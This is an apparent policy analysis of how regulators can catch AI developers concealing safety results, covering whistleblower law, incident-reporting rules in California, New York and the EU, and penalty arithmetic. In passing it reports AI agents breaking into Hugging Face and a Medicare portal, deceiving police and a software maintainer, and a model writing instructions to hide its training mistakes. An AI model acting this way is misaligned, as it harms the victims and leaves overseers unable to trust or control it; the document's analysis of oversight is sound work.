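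Congress can also issue subpoenas. Several of the Democrats who will chair its committees from January 2027 have so far only promised to investigate technology companies, including AI developers. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

Lawsuits can bring out internal documents too, because each side can usually demand relevant records from the other. Investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to a count that Pao and colleagues cite. But companies often settle before trial, and the documents may then stay confidential. A regulator that settles with a developer could insist that the documents be published, as the states did with the tobacco companies.

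New state laws will make it easier to compare what developers tell the authorities with the warnings their leaders receive. From January 2027, New York will require developers of the most capable models to send it confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. Connecticut will require large developers to give their own officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal warnings about catastrophic risk. A director who had received a warning in one of these Connecticut summaries could hardly claim later that staff had withheld it.

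A contradiction between two statements doesn't prove that either was a lie. Pao and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who tells investors that the company's incident-reporting process covers every system, when it covers only one family of models. The executive may be trying to mislead them, or may have forgotten that the process is limited.

Pao and colleagues, law firm partners writing for companies, advise them to put all AI-related statements through a shared review and to record the factual basis for each claim before making it. Companies that did this would make fewer honest mistakes, and investigators would have dated evidence of what the companies knew. But the lawyers also recommend plain, nontechnical language in public, partly because it is harder to measure against a legal or industry definition. Courts often dismiss general claims about safety as "puffery", meaning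 vague sales talk that nobody should rely on. Following this advice may therefore make a company's statements more consistent but also harder to prove false.

### What the law does for insiders

An employee of the invented developer could tell the regulator about the second run, so the regulator would know which records to demand. Whistleblower laws aim to make this safer by forbidding the employer to fire or otherwise punish the employee. An employee who is punished anyway can usually sue for compensation or ask for the job back.

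Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for their employees. The section covers employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to the government or inside the company, and prohibits employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports.

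Section 1102.5 doesn't protect employees who report dangers that break no law. In the institute's example, a company releases a model even though the company's tests show that it can give very effective help with making biological weapons once a user bypasses its safeguards. If the release violated no law, the section wouldn't protect an employee who warned the government.

California partly closed this gap in 2025 with SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections for AI workers. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the law defines employees more narrowly than the vetoed SB 1047 did and sets a higher bar for what they may disclose.

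SB 53 may make it safer for employees to report deception than to report danger. It prohibits misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework, so an employee who reports one is reporting a violation of the law, and section 1102.5 should apply. If leaving out the 41 made the invented developer's account of its compliance misleading, an employee might be safer reporting the omission than reporting that the model was dangerous.

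Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The institute recommends a similar standard for AI workers. In 2025, a draft of the California report on frontier AI appeared to suggest protecting reports of dangerous conduct only if the conduct broke the company's own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since weaker policies would give employees fewer protected grounds for complaint.

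Employees also have to worry about trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. Under federal law, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This exception also fails to cover an employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law. The institute doesn't want the law to protect every disclosure, because a rival could hire an employee to obtain a company's secrets, and a public warning could reveal how to build a weapon. It proposes a government office or hotline that can receive reports securely.

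Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee can't be sure beforehand that a court will do so. Before SB 53 became law, the institute warned that the bill's ban on any "rule, regulation, or policy" against whistleblowing probably didn't cover agreements with individual employees. It preferred the wording of a federal securities law under which no agreement can waive a whistleblower's rights.

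The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would add federal protection for whistleblowers. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security weakness or an "AI violation". This term includes a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, so the bill would protect some people who report dangers that break no current law. Whistleblowers would have six years to bring a claim but would receive no financial reward, unlike people who report securities fraud under an existing federal programme.

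Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, have backed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending in November. The House version had been in committee since May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the committee had not yet held a session to amend and vote on it. Like the FRONTIER Act, both versions will lapse in early January unless Congress acts first.

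A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. In late 2025, the EU also opened a secure channel for reports about AI companies, according to Transformer.

### Channels inside the company

A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in Transformer that they usually came to the press only after raising their concerns internally, often more than once. An internal warning can help a regulator later, because it leaves a dated record that somebody in the company knew about the problem.

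OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over its confidentiality agreements. A late 2025 article in Transformer criticises the policy as vague about what protection employees would get. It also points out that reports go through the company's legal team, which has a conflict of interest because it would have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. OpenAI might also argue that what employees tell the lawyers is legally privileged. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy when the article appeared.

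Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. He told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. He also wants companies to publish how many internal reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not committed to this, so outsiders could read its policy but couldn't tell whether it worked.

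### What happens to insiders who speak

Some insiders do come forward. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after the press reported on these agreements. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI.

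In February 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within days of each other. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig objected to OpenAI's advertising plans, while Mrinank Sharma wrote that it was hard to ensure that principles truly guided actions, without giving details about Anthropic. Neither accused their employer of misleading a regulator, and the 2024 open letter gave no evidence of a particular deception. These cases show that some AI workers will give up money or a job to criticise a developer, but not how many others know about a hidden result and have stayed silent.

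Insiders who raise concerns sometimes lose their jobs, but it is hard to prove that this was the reason. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation. Outsiders also have no good way to rule out retaliation.

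A larger dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Two of the three had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they called OpenAI's stated reasons a pretext and said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this.

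Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the organisation that OpenAI let in to study the attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and had reported it within minutes (Koch, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

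Both sides could be partly right. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job, and he could still have told it something he was not allowed to share. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by telling the three exactly which messages broke which rule. METR presumably also has its correspondence with Korbak, so a regulator wouldn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI to find out what he wrote.

California law might not have protected the researchers even if their account is correct. METR is not a government agency, and a developer doesn't obviously break a law by building a model that is harder to monitor. The researchers could make a stronger claim if they had reported a suspected violation to their managers or the authorities, but the press accounts don't mention such a report.

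According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers wrote that OpenAI's statements about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Employees may become more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because they can't see those grounds. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to working with outside evaluators.

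### Why proof often comes too late or not at all

Deception can take years to prove. The Brown & Williamson memo was 31 years old when the press obtained it, and the investors who sued over the Cruise accident waited more than a year just for permission to continue with the main parts of their case. AI developers often replace their best models within months, so by the time anyone proves that a safety report was deceptive, the model may no longer be in use. The regulator could still use the proof to decide how far to trust the developer's next report, but it would be too late to prevent harm from the model.

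In a large company, it can also be hard to find one person who knew enough to be lying. If the executive at the invented developer signed the report without hearing of the 41, investigators would have to find out whether a manager had deliberately kept the information from him or it had failed to reach him by accident. The manager may have given any instructions orally.

Insiders can be wrong too. An engineer who notices that the 41 is missing from the published report may not know that the company gave it to the regulator in confidence. Suppose 10 of 100 developers are hiding a result. Insiders report six of them, but also mistakenly report five of the 90 honest developers. Six of the 11 reports, about 55%, are correct. A regulator that treated each report as proof would wrongly accuse five honest developers. It would do better to use each report to decide which records to demand, and then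 judge the developer by those records.

### Keeping staff willing to write things down

If internal memos are the best proof of deception, a company can protect itself by not writing them. Lawyers may tell staff to discuss worrying results by phone, or an engineer may write "unexpected behaviour" because he doesn't want a court to read the word "attack". The company's managers would then know less about the danger, and the regulator would have less evidence of what they knew.

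Even an honest developer may worry that its safety records will be used against it. Suppose its engineers do their job well and list 50 ways a model could cause harm, and one of them later happens. In court, the list could make the company look as though it knew about the danger and ignored it. A careless competitor that never made a list would have no such record to be used against it. Connecticut's quarterly summaries could also lead staff to soften their warnings if they know that the directors, and perhaps a judge, will see them. There is little public evidence of how often AI workers already hold back for such reasons.

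One answer is a law requiring developers to log each safety test with its date, settings and result, and to record who received the result and who decided how serious an incident was. Engineers would no longer have to choose between being candid and protecting the company, and the regulator could act on a missing entry without proving why it was missing. The requirement would work better for transcripts and test logs, which software can record automatically, than for opinions, because an employee required to assess a risk in writing can write something bland.

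Another answer, from Ezell and Bucknall's list of policies, is to widen legal privilege so that candid risk assessments stay out of court. But a wider privilege could also hide proof that the company had lied. Tobacco companies, for example, had lawyers oversee some of their research so that they could claim privilege over the results.

A narrower privilege might avoid some of this. It could keep the opinions and predictions in a risk assessment out of private lawsuits while letting the regulator see the whole document. It would not cover test data, and the company would lose the privilege entirely if it had told the regulator the opposite of what the assessment said. If an engineer at the invented developer wrote that the model could probably break into a bank, investors couldn't use the memo in a lawsuit, but the regulator could compare it with the company's report.

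Investors would then find it harder to bring cases like the one against Cruise, and fewer internal documents would become public. That may be acceptable if the regulator has the staff and legal powers to read the assessments itself. If it doesn't, private lawsuits and leaks may be the only ways anyone outside the company sees the documents, and the privilege would mostly help companies with something to hide.

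## How should reporting rules be designed to resist both strategies?

If the law specifies what a developer must report and by when, a regulator can penalise a missing report without finding out why it is missing, so it has to prove deception less often. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's AI Act all do this to some extent. The AI Act is accompanied by a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply.

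American federal law has no equivalent. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents within four business days of deciding that they matter to investors, and that every state requires notice of some leaks of personal data. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed. The White House told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately, but specified no penalty.

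### What the three laws require

The table shows the rules for the largest developers. The California column follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the New York column follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

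| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents to report | Death or injury after someone gets at a model's weights or the developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
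| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
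| False or misleading statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the safety framework, unless made in good faith and reasonable | The same | Finable if the developer gives them in answer to an official request |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
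| Powers to check | No express power to inspect | No express power to inspect, but the office can add reporting duties | The European Commission can demand documents and test the model itself |

California and New York also require large developers to publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk when they release a model. For models that only their own staff use, developers must send summaries of the risks to the state, normally every three months. California lets developers choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the office must agree to the change. Neither state requires developers to list every test they ran, so the invented developer could summarise its first run of network exercises and leave out the second.

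The states' ban on misleading statements would help with that omission because it doesn't require proof of a lie. A false statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive might sincerely but carelessly assure California that the model could solve at most 12 exercises. If the claim concerned catastrophic risk, the company could be in breach even if nobody had told him about the 41. The EU can also fine a developer for negligently misleading it.

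The ban applies to statements made to anyone, so it could also cover a developer that casts doubt on an outsider's evidence of catastrophic risk. It wouldn't cover a misleading attack on a report about fake visa applications, because those applications pose no catastrophic risk.

Several details of the two states' laws favour a developer with something to hide. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty for failing to. A developer that learns its first report was wrong "may" file an amended one, but neither state requires it to. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

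Developers may redact the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This makes it harder to publish an incomplete report that looks complete. But neither law gives the office that receives incident reports an express right to see the unredacted version. The states' attorneys general can subpoena records in an investigation, but they first need a reason to open one.

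No developer is publicly known to have been fined under any of the three laws for the 2026 incidents. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August. California's Attorney General will neither confirm nor deny an investigation under SB 53, and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

### Why most known incidents fall outside SB 53

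California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. It is hard to find a well-known incident from 2026 that clearly meets it.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", most of which involve physical injury or enormous damage. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Nobody appears to have been injured in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers also have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists an unsupervised cyberattack by a model as one way this could happen, but the Hugging Face attack was far too small to qualify.

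A developer must report one kind of event even if it causes no harm. The model must have deceived its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent in the UK tests deceived a software maintainer, and a model in Philadelphia deceived the police, so neither case fits. GPT-5.6 Sol came closer when it wrote instructions to hide its mistakes during training, but OpenAI could reasonably say that hiding a mistake in a routine task doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. The developer has to make this judgement itself, and usually nobody outside the company knows about the event.

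Legislators could have chosen a wider definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzed the bill shortly before it became law, lists the changes legislators made in response to opponents. They limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm, added the exemption for good-faith statements, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier New York State Senate bill covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Hugging Face attack would probably have met that standard, but New York's final law uses California's definition.

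State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI also called for a stronger law in August 2026. It asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, but probably not the false police tip and the visa applications, where the models filled in forms that anyone could use. Developers would also need to be required to report what the monitoring finds.

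When the reporting period starts matters as well as the definition. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a developer might argue that it has found only an odd log entry until its lawyers classify the entry as an incident. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying the classification. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach on 12 August, and OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September. If the laws had covered the breach, New York's deadline would have been 15 August and California's 27 August at the latest, assuming that the record counted as discovery.

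California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised totals. If the total is zero, readers won't be able to tell whether developers had no serious incidents, hid them, or had many that the definition doesn't cover. The law requires yearly advice on whether to update its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not its definition of an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) points out that how California implements the law will have effects well beyond the state.

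### When does it pay to report?

Suppose a developer has discovered an incident that the law covers. Reporting it would cost C in lost sales, delays and legal fees. If the developer stays silent, the incident comes out anyway with probability p, and the developer then pays C plus a penalty F for concealing it. The expected cost of silence is therefore p(C + F). A developer that cares only about money will report if this is greater than C, which means F must be greater than C(1 − p)/p.

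If C is $10 million, the penalty has to exceed $90 million when the incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, but $10 million is enough when the chance is 50%. The next table shows how likely discovery has to be for a given penalty to work, again with C at $10 million. The original New York figures come from Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*.

| Penalty for concealment | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above |
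|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, or a first violation in New York) | 91% |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York) | 77% |
| $10 million (SB 53 before the cut, or a first violation in New York's original bill) | 50% |
| $30 million (a later violation in New York's original bill) | 25% |
| $600 million (the EU maximum for a developer with $20 billion in revenue) | 1.6% |

These are maximum penalties, and a court or regulator could impose much less. But one concealed incident could involve several violations, for instance if the developer also lied about following its safety framework. Five violations at $1 million each would lower the required chance of discovery from 91% to 67%.

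The state penalties alone are therefore too small to make a purely self-interested developer report an expensive incident that it could probably hide. Developers may still report such incidents, because many people are honest even when it costs them money, and a developer caught hiding a break-in could lose customers and staff worth far more than $1 million. Those losses belong in F too, although nobody can estimate them well in advance.

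The chance of discovery also depends on how many employees the developer tells and how many incidents it hides. Suppose that each employee who knows about an incident has an independent 2% chance of revealing it. The incident then has about a 10% chance of coming out if five employees know, and about 64% if 50 do. A developer that wants to hide an incident therefore has a reason to tell very few of its staff. If a developer hides ten incidents and each has an independent 10% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is about 65%, and investigators may then find the others.

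In the model, disclosure costs the same whenever it happens, but a developer may gain a lot from delay. If it discloses an incident two years late, it may already have earned most of what it hoped to earn from the AI model, so disclosure costs it less than C. The developer also has only two options in the model. In practice, it could report the contact with the outside server but omit that the AI model opened files there. That might cost only a fraction of C, and it would look like compliance, so a penalty for silence would not deter it. A regulator needs to penalise misleading reports at least as heavily as missing ones.

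The most awkward omission is the developer that never searches its logs. It has nothing to conceal, so it avoids F altogether. If its incident has a 10% chance of coming out, not searching costs it $1 million on average, whereas searching and reporting the incident would cost $10 million. Raising F doesn't change this comparison, and it makes searching riskier for a developer that might be tempted to hide what it finds. A high penalty for concealment therefore has to come with a duty to monitor models and keep searching the records. OpenAI's proposal to California is useful here, whatever the company's motive.

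### What aviation and medicine do

Based on the model, a regulator could make reporting less burdensome, discovery more likely or concealment more heavily penalized. Other industries have tried all three. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It distinguishes systems meant for learning how to prevent accidents from those meant for accountability, which hold somebody responsible. Few systems do both, because people who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer their mistakes. The paper suggests that a government wanting both may need separate systems.

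American aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines and other aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of accidents and certain serious incidents. For smaller mistakes, the space agency NASA has run a voluntary system since 1976 on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can report it to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, a pilot who can show that he filed a report within ten days will generally avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and the pilot must have had a clean record for the previous five years.

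Voluntary reports are most useful for near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. The hypothetical developer's contact with the outside server was a near miss, unless the model damaged something there. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover most near misses. In the US, medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries, and also about any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to report an agent's break-in at Hugging Face or the Medicare portal even if no one was hurt.

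A mandatory rule still needs enforcement. In 2003, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant pleaded guilty to concealing problems with a device for repairing weakened arteries. It had told the FDA about 172 malfunctions and left out more than 2,600. Employees had tipped off the agency in an anonymous letter. The subsidiary paid $92.4 million. In the model above, a penalty of that size would make reporting the better choice for a company once the chance of discovery passed about 10%.

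Hospitals must also report deaths that a medical device may have caused, and doctors and patients can report problems through an FDA programme called MedWatch. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* argues that AI needs similarly wide coverage because many people may see an incident or part of one. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. One study estimated that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that others had filed.

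This second use matters most for detecting deception. If Hugging Face and OpenAI each describe the same attack, a regulator can compare their accounts. Independent AI incident databases can't do this very well, because they rely largely on press coverage and volunteers and often lack technical details. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* argues that these databases need industry and government support to become much more useful.

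Regulators can also choose between confidential and public reports. Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging to the developer, and lets it describe a security weakness without teaching criminals how to exploit it. But outsiders can't correct a report they never see. Until 2019, the FDA allowed some manufacturers to file summaries of device malfunctions in a database that was closed to the public, so doctors who searched the public database could be falsely reassured about a device. An AI regulator could receive the full report confidentially right away, then publish a shorter version after the victim had fixed the weakness. Anyone affected could then say whether the description was fair.

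### Leniency without shelter for deceivers

Leniency lowers the cost of reporting. Suppose that protection from fines and publicity cuts that cost from $10 million to $4 million, while a developer that somebody else exposes still loses the full $10 million plus the penalty. At a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty needed to make reporting cheaper on average than staying silent falls from $90 million to $30 million. At a 50% chance, reporting is cheaper even with no penalty.

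But a dishonest developer can exploit a lenient regime. It could report the contact with the outside server to gain protection, omit the opened files, and cite its cooperation if the rest came out. It could also keep the whole incident secret until a journalist called, then file a report that evening. In both cases, the regime would reward the concealment it was supposed to prevent.

Competition law offers a partial answer. Under American and European leniency programmes, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape a fine, and those that confess later get less leniency or none, so each member has a reason to confess before the others. An AI developer with an incident in its own logs has no fellow conspirators, but a regulator could still give it a reason to report quickly. The regulator could grant leniency only if the developer reports the incident before a victim, researcher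 or employee does, and could reduce that leniency for each week the developer waits.

Another useful condition comes from aviation, where protection covers honest mistakes but never deliberate falsification. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer only for the facts it reported. The invented developer could avoid a fine for letting its model reach the server but still pay the full penalty for hiding the opened files. It would also have to keep all the logs and hand them over on request, so the regulator could check whether the report was complete. Leniency would reduce the state's penalties, but victims could still claim compensation.

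These conditions shouldn't punish a developer for correcting itself. Anthropic announced three break-ins in July and then found a fourth. If a company lost its protection by adding to its report late, Anthropic would have had a reason to stop searching after the third. A better rule would protect any correction a developer makes before an outsider finds the error, and would require such corrections within a few days.

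A deceptive developer could still pass off a deliberate omission as an oversight and "correct" it when exposure seemed likely. The regulator can make this harder by asking for the log of when staff first opened the relevant files. Even if the regulator sometimes misses the deception, it will at least have the corrected facts, which it might never have had under a harsher regime. Whether this benefit justifies letting some deception go unpunished depends on how many developers are honest, and nobody has good evidence on that.

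### Making it harder to exploit trust

When only the developer has the information, the regulator needs rules that create a record outside the developer's control. A register of tests does this for safety evaluations, because the developer has to announce each test before it knows the result. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes one. New York could probably add one without new legislation, since its office is allowed to set further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency.

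A register doesn't work for incidents, because nobody can announce them in advance. The regulator could instead require each developer to sign a statement every three months that describes how it searched its logs, gives the number of suspicious events it found in each category, and confirms that it knows of no other reportable incident. A developer with nothing to report would have to sign as well. Hiding a known incident would then require a false statement, which could bring a penalty under a suitably worded ban on such statements. A developer that had never searched its logs would have to admit it or lie. The executive who signs would also have a personal reason to ask his staff whether they had left anything out, which could help a bad result reach him.

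Reports from third parties are more useful if the regulator doesn't immediately show them to the developer. Suppose the owner of the outside server tells the regulator that the model opened six files. The regulator could ask the developer for a full account of that day's tests without mentioning the files. If the developer includes them, the regulator has some reason to trust its other reports. If not, the regulator knows which records to demand next. A developer that honestly missed the files would also leave them out, so the omission justifies an inspection but not an accusation.

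Inspectors can check how a developer classified events as well as which ones it reported. A random sample of the events it ranked as harmless would probably reveal a habit of playing incidents down, but a single hidden break-in is more likely to come out through its victim or an employee. Audit laws and whistleblower protection also push developers to report honestly.

Larger developers could pay for all this. New York will charge them for the cost of running its new office. The office's funding therefore won't depend entirely on the state budget, although the fee doesn't guarantee that it can hire people who understand the models.

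### Making it harder to sow doubt

Even when outsiders have evidence, a developer can dispute what it means. Rules that settle as much as possible before anyone knows the result make this harder.

The easiest place to start is the definition of a reportable incident. In October, Anthropic and the White House described a model's conduct on government websites very differently. If the definition depended on harm, they could argue for months about whether the incident was reportable. A rule based on conduct, such as any submission of false information to a government system, would only require them to establish whether a model had submitted the forms. The developer could still argue that the incident was harmless, but it would already have reported it.

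A fixed definition can also miss new kinds of behaviour, and a developer may design its tests or write its reports to stay just outside the wording. The regulator therefore needs some power to update the definition, but only for future events, since a developer could fairly complain if the regulator changed the definition to cover a past incident.

Evidence has to survive long enough for someone to examine it. After an aircraft accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage and flight recordings until the NTSB takes charge of them. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents, but it has no similar rule for transcripts or the model itself. If a developer replaces the model a month after an outsider's test, it can say that the finding no longer applies and that nobody can repeat the test. A rule could require developers to keep the tested version, along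 with its safeguards and instructions, whenever a credible outsider reports a serious problem. Storing this data would cost very little compared with training the model.

Someone other than the developer and its critic should then decide what the evidence shows. The NTSB, for example, is separate from the FAA and can't impose penalties. It invites aircraft makers and airlines to help investigate because they understand their equipment best, but it excludes their lawyers and writes the conclusions itself.

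An AI review panel could work similarly. In the case of Anthropic's objection to the instructions in the UK tests, the panel could ask the institute and the company to agree beforehand on clearer instructions, the number of runs, and what result would count against each side's explanation. It would then run the test and publish the result even if one side disliked it. An honest developer should welcome this because the test might prove the developer right. A developer that only wanted to prolong the argument would have to refuse in public or find a new objection after agreeing to the method.

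The panel would need a deadline, because a developer that wanted delay could benefit from a long review. The regulator should also be able to take temporary precautions while the panel works, such as restricting the disputed use of a model. These precautions would sometimes hurt a developer whose objection turned out to be right, but a short deadline would limit the harm.

Some requirements work against both strategies. Preserved logs can confirm an outsider's finding or reveal a break-in that nobody outside the company knew about. Public reports let outsiders check the company and make it harder for the company to change its story later. But strong rules against one strategy may push a developer towards the other. If inspections make it hard to hide a bad test result, the developer may release the result and attack the test. If an independent panel quickly rejects such attacks, the developer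 may try to stop outsiders from running the test. Rules that cover only one strategy could therefore look more successful than they are.

### What the rules cost

Reporting rules burden small companies most, because much of the work costs about the same whatever a company's size. If a compliance team costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 20% for one earning $10 million. SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore impose most of their duties only on large developers. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

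A simple rule would require small developers to file a short report if a model breaks into someone else's system, but not to issue quarterly statements or publish frameworks. Reports by victims would cover some of the incidents this rule misses, at no cost to the developer.

A large developer may have to report one incident to California, New York, the EU, investors and the victim, all with different deadlines. A common form would save work. California and New York can both accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting standard instead of their own, but only New York requires developers to send it copies of the federal reports. California could therefore have less information than New York about incidents at companies based in California.

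Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to reporting to a regulator than to publishing. A regulator can receive the exact instructions for a test, or details of how a safeguard works, without making them public. Both state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests and limit which officials can see reports on internal models. But if a regulator misses something in a confidential file, it can't count on a journalist or a rival company to notice it.

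The security risk is more serious. A good report on how an agent broke into a network also shows others how to do it, and a central archive of such reports would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. The first report could leave out working attack code and passwords, and inspectors could read the most sensitive logs on the developer's premises. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread for almost 36 hours in a public inbox. A regulator that demands reports within 72 hours needs a secure channel for receiving them and someone on duty to read them.
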